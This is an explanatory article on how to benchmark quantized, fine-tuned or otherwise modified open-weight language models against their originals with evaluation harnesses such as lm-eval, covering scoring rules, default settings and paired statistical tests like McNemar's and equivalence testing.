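# Measuring capability change in modified open-weight language models with standard evaluation harnesses

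## What is compared when a modified model is benchmarked

A language model is a program that predicts text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers. Small current models have about a billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at 93 days on December 3, 2026, measured from the day a proprietary model first reached the open-weight leader's score. Much of the research on modified models uses smaller and older ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights and dates from 2024.

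Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, most commonly by quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. This format divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale per block, and rounds each weight to one of sixteen integers. A slightly more complex 4-bit format shrank Llama-3.1-8B from about 15,300 to 4,700 mebibytes in 42 seconds. On Kurt's server, the compressed model generated 5.1 tokens (word pieces) per second, compared with 2.8 for the original.

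Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of text, either adjusting all the weights or training a small added component called an adapter. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens, and keep the rest. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, most simply by averaging them.

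Someone who quantizes a model hopes its answers will stay the same, while someone who uses unlearning wants to remove specific knowledge or abilities without affecting others. Both have to show that the model still has the knowledge and abilities it was meant to keep. The usual evidence is a delta, which is the modified model's benchmark score minus the original, or baseline, model's score, in percentage points.

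### Why researchers run a harness on its default settings

An evaluation harness is software that gives any model a fixed set of benchmark questions and scores its output by fixed rules. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, built the most widely used one, lm-eval, in 2021. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that they had often struggled to reproduce other papers' results. Many papers came without evaluation code, and the prompts they printed were often tidied versions of what the code had sent to the model. Anyone testing a new model had to rewrite each benchmark from scratch or get dozens of small libraries to work. To solve these problems, EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* recommends testing every model on the same inputs with the same codebase.

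A standard harness is attractive for before-and-after comparisons first because it is inexpensive and easy to use. *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, EleutherAI's description of its own software, lists more than 60 benchmarks, and a user starts a run with a single command. The software loads quantized models and adapters directly, so the user can test the modified model by repeating the command with a different model name. Human graders would catch things that fixed rules miss, but Biderman and colleagues point out that smaller groups can't afford to pay them.

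The second attraction of lm-eval is that researchers who keep its default settings can compare new results with older ones. Each benchmark has defaults for the prompt, the worked examples and the scoring. According to Biderman and colleagues, the maintainers choose these by following, in order, any consensus among people who train models, any clear official implementation, the usual practice of people who evaluate models, and their own preference. The practice of comparing results this way continues. *HADVQ* (2026), which introduces a compression method, compares compressed Llama models with the originals on six lm-eval benchmarks and groups the results by the version of the harness that produced them.

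Default settings also prevent most attempts to choose settings that favor a desired result. Without them, a researcher who hopes to show that compression did no harm could try five prompts and publish the one on which the two models score closest. The researcher still picks the benchmarks, however, and defaults do not protect against a model trained with them in mind. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to fit the exact question format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran on lm-eval. Such a model can gain points over its baseline without getting better at anything a user would notice.

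### The benchmarks that recur

That leaderboard is a large part of why the same few benchmarks appear in paper after paper. Its first version included MMLU, GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag. A harder second version, released in 2024, included MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH and MuSR.

| Benchmark | What the items are | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law | about 14,000 |
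| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in 14 disciplines, most with ten options | 12,032 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps | about 1,320 |
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | about 2,380 and 1,170 |
| HellaSwag | Short everyday scenes, each with four possible continuations | about 10,000 |
| GPQA | Expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 448 |
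| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length | about 540 |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks, many of them artificial puzzles | about 6,500 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries, with a question that takes several inferences | about 760 |

The counts are for the portion that a harness normally runs, and published figures can differ. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, gives 14,079 test questions, while *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives 14,042. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, and its Diamond subset has 198. Researchers also run only part of a benchmark. *HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit arithmetic inside a model, used 295 ARC-Challenge questions and about 10,000 from HellaSwag.

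A benchmark's size matters because a change in score reflects a change in the number of questions answered correctly. One percentage point is four or five questions on GPQA and about 140 on MMLU.

MMLU covers a wide range of subjects. One sample question in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, and another asks which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's blood results after thyroid surgery. Guessing gives a score of 25%. GPT-3, the strongest model they tested under their standard prompts, scored 43.9%, and they estimated expert performance at about 90%. By 2024 the leading models were all scoring 86 to 87%, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built a harder version. They ran eight modest models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. Then they added new problems and extra wrong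 options, and experts checked the result. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on this version than on MMLU.

### Three claims from one table

Kurt ran lm-eval with its default settings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions, and on thirteen quantized copies. The table compares the 16-bit baseline with one 4-bit copy and the most heavily compressed 3-bit copy.

| Benchmark | Baseline, 16-bit | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | Delta | 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | Delta |
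|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.63 | 77.41 | −0.22 | 68.31 | −9.32 |
| HellaSwag | 72.51 | 72.35 | −0.16 | 71.87 | −0.64 |
| IFEval | 78.93 | 79.06 | +0.13 | 73.89 | −5.04 |
| MMLU | 63.50 | 62.43 | −1.07 | 59.31 | −4.19 |

A reader who looks at the 4-bit columns may conclude that the score did not change, that the model's ability did not change, or that the two models are interchangeable. People easily move from one of these conclusions to the next. Kurt does this too, first warning that small gains over the baseline may be noise, then concluding that mid-sized formats "preserve capabilities surprisingly well".

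A claim that the score did not change applies only to one set of questions, one prompt and one scoring rule. On GSM8K the claim looks safe, since a delta of −0.22 is three problems out of some 1,320. On MMLU the delta of −1.07 is about 150 questions, and it takes a statistical test to tell whether that exceeds the noise. Kurt's GSM8K figures, which barely change, use a lenient rule for finding the final number in the model's text. Under lm-eval's strict rule, which requires a set answer format, the score drops about ten points, from 24.64 for the baseline to 14.48 for the 4-bit copy.

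The claim that a model's ability did not change goes beyond the questions in the benchmark. Biderman and colleagues stress that hardly anyone cares about the score itself. A benchmark stands in for a broader ability, and its validity is how well it does so. They say they designed lm-eval to make measurements consistent, whatever the benchmark's validity. Showing that an ability is unchanged therefore requires more than one test of it. For arithmetic reasoning, a researcher might add GSM-Hard, which *UMAS* (2026) describes as GSM8K's problems with much larger and less common numbers. If the 4-bit copy matched the unmodified model on GSM8K but scored lower on GSM-Hard, a researcher who ran only GSM8K would have missed the loss.

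The 3-bit compression that lowered one model's GSM8K score by more than nine points lowered its HellaSwag score by 0.64, and two other 3-bit copies scored about a point above the baseline on HellaSwag. Kurt reads this as a sign that quantization noise has little effect on HellaSwag performance. It also means that a flat HellaSwag score is weak evidence about a model's other abilities, such as arithmetic.

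Interchangeability is the strictest standard. If one model can replace the other without anyone noticing, the two should give the same answers to the same questions, and equal total scores do not guarantee that. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scores 77.3% at 16 bits and 77.1% in a 4-bit format, yet 2.72% of the items flip, which means that one model gets them right and the other wrong. With totals that close, nearly as many items must have turned right as turned wrong. An older 4-bit format scores 77.2%, slightly closer to the 16-bit total, but it matches the 16-bit model less well item by item, with a flip rate of 4.08%.

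*HiFA4* reports a starker case, though it counts any changed prediction as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another. When the experimenters switched part of the computation in Qwen3-8B to 4-bit numbers in the most direct way, about 16% of its MMLU predictions changed (2,283 of roughly 14,000). Accuracy over the study's four benchmarks fell by only 1.12 points. That may be fine for a user who only needs a certain share of right answers, but a hospital or bank that has already checked the original model's answers on its own cases would have to check again.

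A harness usually scores multiple-choice items from the model's probabilities, without generating text, so even full agreement on those items would leave written answers untested. Some damage appears only in generated text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports that 23% of the responses from a 3-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell into repetition, compared with 1% for a Qwen model compressed by the same method. Showing that two models are interchangeable therefore also requires testing the kind of output people will use. Kurt advises validating the final choice of format on the target workload.

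### Old benchmarks for new comparisons

Most of these benchmarks are easy by the standards of late 2026, but researchers keep using them because they can compare new results with earlier ones. Rankings of the strongest models rely on newer collections of tests, which keep changing. Raschka, for example, had to use a separate index built for comparison over time because the evaluations in the better-known Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index change between versions.

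A benchmark's age matters less when a modified model is compared only with its original version, rather than with frontier models. Both runs use the same questions and settings, and the comparison needs a baseline score well above guessing and well below perfect. Llama-3.1-8B's baseline of 63.5 on MMLU leaves plenty of room for a loss to show, and the 3-bit copy did score lower, at 59.31.

*HADVQ* shows how a low baseline can spoil a comparison between modified models. Its smallest Llama model, with one billion weights, scores 31.48 on ARC-Challenge before compression, and guessing scores about 25. Compressed to 2.41 and 2.535 bits per weight, the model scores 23.12 and 23.46. Both copies are at the level of guessing, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. HellaSwag, where the baseline is 47.76, still does, with scores of 33.58 and 36.01.

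An easy benchmark can make a real difference between strong models look small. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o one point ahead of GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU but nine points ahead on the harder MMLU-Pro. An easy test could similarly understate a real difference between a large open-weight model of 2026 and its compressed copy.

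## How a harness turns a model's output into a score

Kurt's baseline score of 77.63 on GSM8K means that a program found the right number in the model's text for 1,024 of 1,319 problems. Getting from the model to that percentage takes several steps. Most have settings, many of which can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### One GSM8K problem, from task file to score

A user starts a run by naming a model and one or more tasks. In lm-eval, a task is a short text file that names the dataset, contains a prompt template and specifies how the software scores the reply. According to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, the software then fills the template from each row of the dataset, sends the resulting requests to the model, passes the responses through filters, scores the filtered responses and averages the scores.

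The GSM8K template adds little more than two labels to the problem. EleutherAI's *Your First Task* shows a file for a task of this kind, with a prompt made up of "Question:", the problem, and "Answer:" on a new line. A log on Hugging Face from another harness has an item in the same form, which asks how much Barbara spent on four half-pound steaks at $15 a pound and a pound and a half of chicken breasts at $8 a pound. The reference solution ends in "#### 42", because GSM8K solutions put the final number after four hash signs. The wording is "4 1/2 pound steaks", so a model could take it to mean four and a half pounds, answer $79.50 and get no credit.

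The GSM8K task in lm-eval places five problems with written solutions, called few-shot examples, before the new problem. They show the model the format as much as the arithmetic, since every solution ends in a line with hash signs. According to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, the default method draws examples at random. The random seed is fixed, however, so two runs with the same settings draw the same examples.

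The model then generates its reply one token at a time. The sample task file turns random sampling off, so the software takes the most probable token at each step. Generation ends when a stop string appears (a blank line, in the sample file) or when the reply reaches the output limit.

An extraction filter now has to find the answer in the reply. For GSM8K, lm-eval applies two filters to the same text and reports a score for each. Strict-match accepts only a number that follows four hash signs. Flexible-extract takes the last number anywhere in the reply. Here is how they treat five invented replies to the Barbara problem:

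| How the reply ends | Strict-match | Flexible-extract |
|---|---|---|
| "30 + 12 = 42. `#### 42`" | 42, correct | 42, correct |
| "So Barbara spent $42." | nothing found, incorrect | 42, correct |
| "`#### 42` (30 for steak, 12 for chicken)" | 42, correct | 12, incorrect |
| "The steaks cost $30 and the chicken", cut off at the output limit | nothing found, incorrect | 30, incorrect |
| "30 and 12 make forty-two dollars." | nothing found, incorrect | 12, incorrect |

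The third reply passes only the strict filter, even though people usually describe flexible-extract as the lenient one. Other tools have the same pair of rules. The training library Oumi has a version of the strict rule, with a code comment saying that it "also tests the formatting of the model". A modification that changes only how a model ends its replies can therefore change the strict score a lot. That would explain how Kurt's 4-bit copy lost about ten points under one filter and almost nothing under the other. Rules with the same name can also differ in detail. The version in XTuner, another training library, searches only the last 300 characters to save time, so it would miss a correct answer followed by a long afterthought.

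lm-eval removes commas, dollar signs and a final period before comparing the extracted number with the reference. An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The model answers each item once by default. If the user asks for several replies, lm-eval reduces them to one score per item, for example by majority vote.

The benchmark score is the mean of these ones and zeros, and lm-eval prints a standard error next to it. Biderman and colleagues describe this as a bootstrap estimate: the software redraws the items at random many times and measures how much the average moves. For items that are simply right or wrong, the result is very close to a formula, where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of items:

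standard error ≈ √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.7763 and *n* = 1,319, this gives a standard error of 1.15 percentage points, which estimates how much the score would vary on a new set of similar questions. It doesn't include variation from rerunning the model or rewording the prompt, and it applies to a single score, not to the difference between two.

### The Key Problem

"Forty-two dollars" is a correct answer to the Barbara problem, but both filters reject it. A rule for numbers written as words could handle this case and still miss "three and a half dozen dollars". Biderman and colleagues call the general difficulty the Key Problem. The same content can take many forms, and no mechanical test can establish whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for judging whether they do are language models, which are what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

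A benchmark can score a model's replies in three ways. It can restrict the possible answers so that a simple program can check them, use an automatic metric or another model to judge the replies, or pay people to judge them. People are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes, particularly about facts. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference answer. They take little compute and give repeatable results, but they are poor at recognizing paraphrases. A grading model can recognize paraphrases but has its own flaws. In a before-and-after comparison, it may also treat a change in style as a change in quality.

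Most widely used benchmarks therefore restrict the answer, most often by using multiple choice. Others ask for a number or a short string, or force the output into a set format during generation. In a few areas, such as IFEval's instructions or model-written code, a program can check the answer directly. Restricting the answer also narrows what the benchmark measures, since choosing the right diagnosis from four options is a different task from writing one.

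### Log-likelihood scoring

Because the answers are fixed in advance, the harness can measure the probability the model assigns to each option without having it write anything. Suppose a prompt contains a question about which planet has the shortest year, four planets labeled A to D, and then "Answer:". The harness sends four requests, each with the prompt plus one letter, and gets back the probability of that letter. The probabilities below are invented.

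| Option | Baseline model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| A. Venus | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| B. Mercury (correct) | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| C. Mars | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| D. Earth | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The software compares answer options by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each one. EleutherAI's code scores an item 1 if the correct option has the highest log-likelihood, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline scores 1 and the modified model scores 0, the item has flipped.

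Most of the change in this example could have happened without affecting the score. If the modified model had given Mercury 0.37 and Venus 0.34, the item would still have scored 1, although Mercury's lead would have shrunk from 31 points to three. This kind of score changes only when the top-ranked answer changes. A tiny modification can therefore flip an item if the baseline's top answers were nearly tied, while an item with a wide margin can keep the same score even after a large modification.

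In both columns the four probabilities add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of everything else the model might have written, and it doesn't affect the score. A model that assigns 0.90 to starting an explanation and only 0.04 to its most probable letter can still get the item right. This matters after fine-tuning, which can change how a model tends to begin a reply without changing which letter it ranks first.

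The model generates no text in log-likelihood tasks, so temperature, stop strings, the output limit and extraction filters have no effect. It also has no room to write out its reasoning before answering, as many recent models do at length. lm-eval has an option to turn this reasoning on, but version 0.4.12 blocks it for multiple-choice tasks (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). In earlier versions the combination failed silently, so a user could think that reasoning was on when it was not.

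Log-likelihood tasks also require access to the model's probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine has this access, but many commercial services do not provide it. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists the OpenAI and Anthropic chat interfaces as suitable for generative tasks only. Someone who tests the modified model locally but reaches the baseline through one of these chat interfaces cannot run log-likelihood tasks on both.

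### Raw and length-normalized accuracy

MMLU's options are single letters, so their probabilities are directly comparable. ARC and HellaSwag work differently in lm-eval. The harness scores the full text of each option as a continuation of the question, and the options vary in length. The log-likelihood of option *i* is the sum over its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

LL(*i*) = log *P*(token 1 | prompt) + log *P*(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

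Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long options start at a disadvantage. To correct for this, lm-eval reports a second score that divides each sum by the option's length in characters, *L*(*i*):

acc = share of items on which the option with the highest LL(*i*) is correct

acc_norm = share of items on which the option with the highest LL(*i*) / *L*(*i*) is correct

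An invented item shows how they come apart. The question is why a metal spoon gets hot in a bowl of soup.

| Option | Characters | LL | LL per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 5 | −4.0 | −0.80 |
| Soup is wet | 11 | −9.9 | −0.90 |
| Heat moves through the metal (correct) | 28 | −11.2 | −0.40 |
| Metal produces its own heat | 27 | −16.2 | −0.60 |

Under raw accuracy, the model's answer is "Steam", which has a probability of about 1 in 55. The correct option has five words, and even if each has a probability of about 11%, the whole phrase has a probability of roughly 1 in 73,000. But the correct option is the most probable of the four per character, so the item scores 0 on acc and 1 on acc_norm.

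Length normalization can also overcorrect. A long technical name may be hard to predict at its first syllable and almost certain after that, so dividing by its many characters makes it look more probable than it should. Neither raw nor length-normalized scoring is right for every item. EleutherAI's *Scoring and Metrics* lists both as automatic for multiple-choice tasks, so a researcher gets two measures of the change from one pair of runs and can report the smaller. Choosing the metric before the run removes the temptation to do this.

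### Averaging over subjects

MMLU also requires a choice of how to average, because lm-eval treats it as 57 separate tasks, one per subject. A micro average is the share of all questions answered correctly, so each question counts equally. A macro average is the mean of the 57 subject accuracies, which gives small subjects as much weight as large ones. Biderman and colleagues consider the micro average correct for MMLU because the benchmark's official script computes it. They warn that the choice moves results by several percentage points and that papers often don't say which average they used.

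Professional law has about 1,500 questions, while several subjects have only 100. If a modified model gets ten points worse at professional law and stays the same everywhere else, the micro average falls by about 1.1 points and the macro average by less than 0.2. If the ten-point loss is instead in a subject with 100 questions, the micro average falls by 0.07 points and the macro average again by less than 0.2. Modifications such as unlearning target a few subjects, so a large drop in a targeted subject can leave both averages nearly unchanged and be visible only in the per-subject scores.

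### What a default is

Biderman and colleagues describe the maintainers of lm-eval as opinionated about how to run each benchmark, though not about which benchmarks to run. Each task's default is what the maintainers consider good practice. Their first preference is to follow the people who train models, for four reasons. Trainers are harder to persuade than people who only evaluate. Many trainers keep their models private, so others have to copy their procedure to get a comparable number. They tend to be the first to learn how to test a new kind of model. They also have enough standing that many users will follow them anyway. Apart from the third, these reasons have more to do with getting people to use the same procedure than with the quality of the measurement.

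Agreement is a sensible goal for a shared tool. EleutherAI describes the order as "guidelines and not rules" and says it limits the harm when people compare scores across papers, which EleutherAI discourages but expects to continue. The order does not make the default a neutral measure of ability, and other maintainers have chosen differently for the same benchmark. lm-eval's GSM8K task has five worked examples. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, from a collection that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains, has ten, and Confident AI's *GSM8K* has three and does not allow more. EvalScope's prompt ends by telling the model to put its final answer in a box, a format that strict-match would reject.

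A harness's default settings can distort a before-and-after comparison if they suit one model better than the other. A prompt format that suited the original model will usually suit a quantized copy, because quantization leaves the model's training unchanged. Fine-tuning, however, can change which format suits the model. If someone fine-tunes a base model on conversations and then tests it with the old prompt format, the difference in scores combines any change in ability with a change in how well the format suits the model.

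The newest stable release of lm-eval is 0.4.12, from May 11, 2026. A preview of version 0.5 is available, but EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models* says some of its details may still change. According to EleutherAI's *Migration Guide*, existing task files and the chat-template options work the same in both versions. The table gives the defaults that matter most when comparing two models.

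| Setting | Default, May 2026 | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | None unless the task file gives a number (GSM8K: 5) | Task file; the user can override it |
| Chat template | Off | The run |
| Output token limit | No general value | Task file, otherwise the software that runs the model |
| Temperature | No general value; sampling is off for GSM8K | Task file; the user can override it |
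| Numerical precision | No general value | Model arguments, otherwise the software that runs the model |
| Batch size | 1 | The run |
| Random seeds | 0, 1234, 1234, 1234 | The run |
| Replies per item | 1 | Task file; the user can override it |

A chat template wraps the prompt in the markers used in a conversational model's training. With the template off, an instruction-tuned model gets bare text. The code in EleutherAI's *Entry Points* prints a warning if the template is off and the model's arguments contain "inst" or "chat". Because this check depends only on the name, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct triggers it, but a compressed copy in a folder called "llama-q4" does not. A user who follows the warning will turn the template on for the original and leave it off for the copy.

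The default output limit and precision depend on the backend, the software that loads and runs the model. In the 0.4 releases of 2024, the Hugging Face backend stopped at 256 tokens unless the task set another limit, and it loaded weights in the precision declared in the model's files. A later backend can change either default even if the task stays the same, so it is safer to state both explicitly.

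New versions also change the tasks. Besides the reasoning option, Sutawika and colleagues list several corrections in 0.4.12 that alter prompts or scoring. A cleaning step had been corrupting GPQA answers that contained brackets. In MMLU-Pro, the answers to worked examples were placed in the user's part of the conversation when the chat template was on. The reading test RACE had lost the body of its questions, and one of IFEval's checks matched too much text. An earlier release, 0.4.6, changed the spacing between question and answer under chat templates, which they say affects multiple-choice tasks in particular. Each change may improve the benchmark, but it also makes it invalid to compare a baseline score from an old version with the modified model's score from a new one. The EleutherAI task format includes a version number for this reason, and contributors are supposed to raise it whenever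 a change breaks comparability.

### Matching the two runs

A valid comparison needs both runs to share these settings, which repeating the command on the same machine usually ensures:

- the version of lm-eval and of each task
- the backend and its version
- the worked examples, their number and the seed that selects them
- the chat template and any system instruction
- the temperature, stop strings and output limit
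- the batch size and the precision of the calculations
- the items, the extraction filter, the metric and the averaging rule

When the modification is quantization, the stored weights differ in precision on purpose. The calculations that use them should still run at the same precision for both models, unless the modification changes that too.

The backend is on the list because different programs can produce slightly different output from the same weights. EleutherAI treats Hugging Face's library as the reference and supplies a script for checking against it the results from vLLM, a faster program. People testing compression often make the mistake of running the compressed model in the program it was compressed for and taking the baseline score from another.

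Two runs with identical settings can still give the models different inputs. If the user turns on the chat template, lm-eval applies each model's own, and a fine-tuned model may come with a new one. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, can differ too. For models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, the Hugging Face backend tries to rebuild the tokenizer from the model file unless the user points it to a separate copy. Using the original tokenizer for both runs is safer and much faster, provided that the modification did not change the vocabulary. Batches can also differ when the batch size is automatic, because the software looks for the largest batch that fits in memory and a compressed model leaves more memory free.

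Much of this is easy to check afterwards in the results file, which records the model arguments, batch size, seeds, any generation settings the user supplied, the code version and details of the tokenizer. Comparing the two files line by line should show few differences besides the model's name, the date and the scores.

An item-by-item comparison also needs the per-item log. In lm-eval, this log is off by default for command-line runs, which EleutherAI's *Evaluation Config* governs, but the equivalent Python function collects it by default. According to EleutherAI's *CLI Reference*, the `--log_samples` option turns the log on and requires an output folder.

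For every item, the log should include an identifier, the exact prompt, the reference answer and the score. For multiple-choice items, it should also include the log-likelihood of every option, so that a researcher can see how close each decision was and compute either kind of accuracy. For generative items, it should also include the full unfiltered reply and the extracted answer. With the full reply, a researcher can apply a different filter later without rerunning the model, and tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format.

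Reading a few replies before the full run also helps. EleutherAI recommends a ten-item trial for commercial chat models to confirm that the filter extracts answers correctly, and the same trial is worth running on a newly modified model.

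## The statistics of a difference between two scores

With a per-item log from each run, a researcher can compare the two models' scores on each question. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) checks that both runs used the same prompts by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the full prompts, and discards a comparison if fewer than 99% of the shared items have matching hashes.

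Each matched item falls into one of four groups. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of items in each group for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks, with 25,282 items in total. The modified version stores the attention cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the same statistics apply to weight changes.

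| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Modified right | *d* = 9,487 | *c* = 1,042 |
| Modified wrong | *b* = 1,241 | *a* = 13,512 |

The baseline's score is (*b* + *d*)/*N*, or 42.43%, and the modified model's is (*c* + *d*)/*N*, or 41.65%. Subtracting the first from the second removes *d*:

delta = (*c* − *b*) / *N* = (1,042 − 1,241) / 25,282 = −0.79 percentage points

A delta therefore depends only on the flips and the number of items. Here 2,283 items flipped, a flip rate of 9.03%, and all but 199 of those flips canceled out.

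### The standard error of a delta

To find out how much a delta would vary on a new set of similar questions, give each item a value of +1 if only the modified model got it right, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 if the two agree. The delta is the average of these values. If *P*(*b*) and *P*(*c*) are the probabilities that a new item lands in each of the two flip groups, the variance of one item's value is

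variance = *P*(*b*) + *P*(*c*) − (*P*(*c*) − *P*(*b*))²

If the modification made no true difference to accuracy, the two probabilities are equal and the squared term vanishes. What remains is the flip rate, *f*. The variance of an average over *N* items is *N* times smaller, so

standard error of the delta = √( *f* / *N* )

For the Llama comparison this is √(0.0903 / 25,282), or 0.19 percentage points. The squared term is less than a thousandth of the flip rate, so it hardly matters even if the drop is real.

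A harness prints a standard error next to each score, and it is tempting to combine the two by squaring them, adding, and taking the square root. Both scores here have a standard error of 0.31 points, which gives 0.44 for the difference, more than twice the correct figure. That method suits two models that answered different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains what goes wrong when the questions are the same. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores together, and the subtraction removes that shared bad luck. In symbols, where SE is a standard error and *r* is the correlation between the two models' item scores:

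SE(delta)² = SE(baseline)² + SE(modified)² − 2 *r* × SE(baseline) × SE(modified)

In the Llama table, the correlation *r* is 0.81. In Miller's invented examples of two competing models, it ranges from 0.37 to 0.64, so a paired comparison gains more precision when one model is a modified copy of the other.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the delta. It excludes zero with the paired standard error (−1.16 to −0.42) but includes zero with the larger one (−1.65 to +0.07).

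Kurt's 4-bit copy of the same model, which lost 1.07 points on MMLU, is a similar case. If the two runs were independent, the standard error would be 0.58 points and the loss would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Singh found a median flip rate of 14% for MMLU in public records of compressed models. At that rate, the paired standard error is 0.32 points, and the loss is more than three times as large. The loss would remain significant at any flip rate up to about 40%, so the choice of questions in MMLU is very unlikely to explain it.

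### McNemar's test

If a modification has no net effect on accuracy, each flip is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Quinn McNemar used this idea in 1947 to compare two percentages measured on the same people. Kübler and colleagues apply an exact, one-sided version to language models.

The Llama comparison has 2,283 flips. If each were equally likely to go either way, about 1,142 would go against the modified model, with a standard deviation of 24. The actual number was 1,241, more than four standard deviations higher. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of a count at least that high if the two models were equally good. This probability, called the p-value, is 0.000017 here. By convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, though Kübler and colleagues note that the threshold has no deeper meaning.

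The test is exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of McNemar's approximation, (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). The gain in accuracy matters mostly when there are few flips. The test is one-sided because it tests only for losses, which halves the p-value whenever the modified model did worse. A one-sided test suits compression, which people rarely expect to improve a model. Fine-tuning can raise or lower a score, so a two-sided test is safer there. The researcher should choose between the two before seeing the scores.

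Kübler and colleagues point out that the number of items needed for a 95% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 points depends on the flip rate. The test needs about 244,000 items at a flip rate of 9% and about 81,000 at 3%. For a drop of a given size, extra flips in both directions only add noise.

### Why no significant difference is not equivalence

A large p-value does not prove that compression left a model unharmed, though people who compress models usually hope for one and may report it as proof. A small test can miss a large loss. With 100 items and a flip rate of 9%, the standard error is three points, and a true drop of five points would go undetected about half the time. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the same mistake in psychology. By August 2016, one journal had published 108 articles containing the words "no effect", and almost all based that conclusion on a nonsignificant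 result.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that the true difference between two models is smaller than a margin *m* that the researcher declared in advance, though no test can show that the difference is exactly zero. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the modified model is worse by *m* or more, and the other to reject the possibility that it is better by *m* or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can call the models equivalent within *m*. Equivalently, the researcher can check that the 90% interval, 1.645 standard errors either side of the delta, lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

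Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. Two results, each checked against two margins, produce all four. The results are the Llama comparison above and Kurt's GSM8K delta of −0.22 on 1,319 problems, with an assumed flip rate of 7.7%, the median Singh found for that benchmark.

| Comparison | 90% interval | Margin | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within the margin? |
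|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache, six benchmarks | −1.1 to −0.5 | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit cache, six benchmarks | −1.1 to −0.5 | 1 point | Yes | No |
| 4-bit copy, GSM8K | −1.5 to +1.0 | 2 points | No | Yes |
| 4-bit copy, GSM8K | −1.5 to +1.0 | 1 point | No | No |

The 8-bit cache almost certainly lowers accuracy on these benchmarks, and almost certainly by less than two points. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user. People most often misreport outcomes like the one in the last row, treating a delta of −0.22 as no change when the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than a point.

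The conclusion now depends on the margin, which statistics can't supply. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample size allows them to study. This is practical, but it gives a looser margin to those who test fewer items. For a modified model, it makes more sense to base the margin on how the model will be used. If a company would reject a replacement model for getting one more answer in a hundred wrong, its margin is one percentage point, however many items it runs.

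### How many items an equivalence test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of items, on the assumption that the true difference is zero:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *f* / *m*²

The first number sets the 5% error rate, and the second is meant to give 80% power, an 80% chance that the test succeeds when the models are equal. With MMLU's flip rate of 0.14 and a margin of 0.02, this gives 2,164 items. Halving the margin to 0.01 takes four times as many, 8,656, because the margin is squared.

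These counts are too low for 80% power. At 2,164 items, each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time by chance. The two failures can't happen together, since one requires a delta that is too low and the other a delta that is too high, so the whole procedure fails 40% of the time and has 60% power. Lakens's formula corrects for this by using 1.282 in place of 0.842, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) does the same when the true difference is zero. With that correction, MMLU needs about 3,000 items for a margin of two points and 11,990 for one point.

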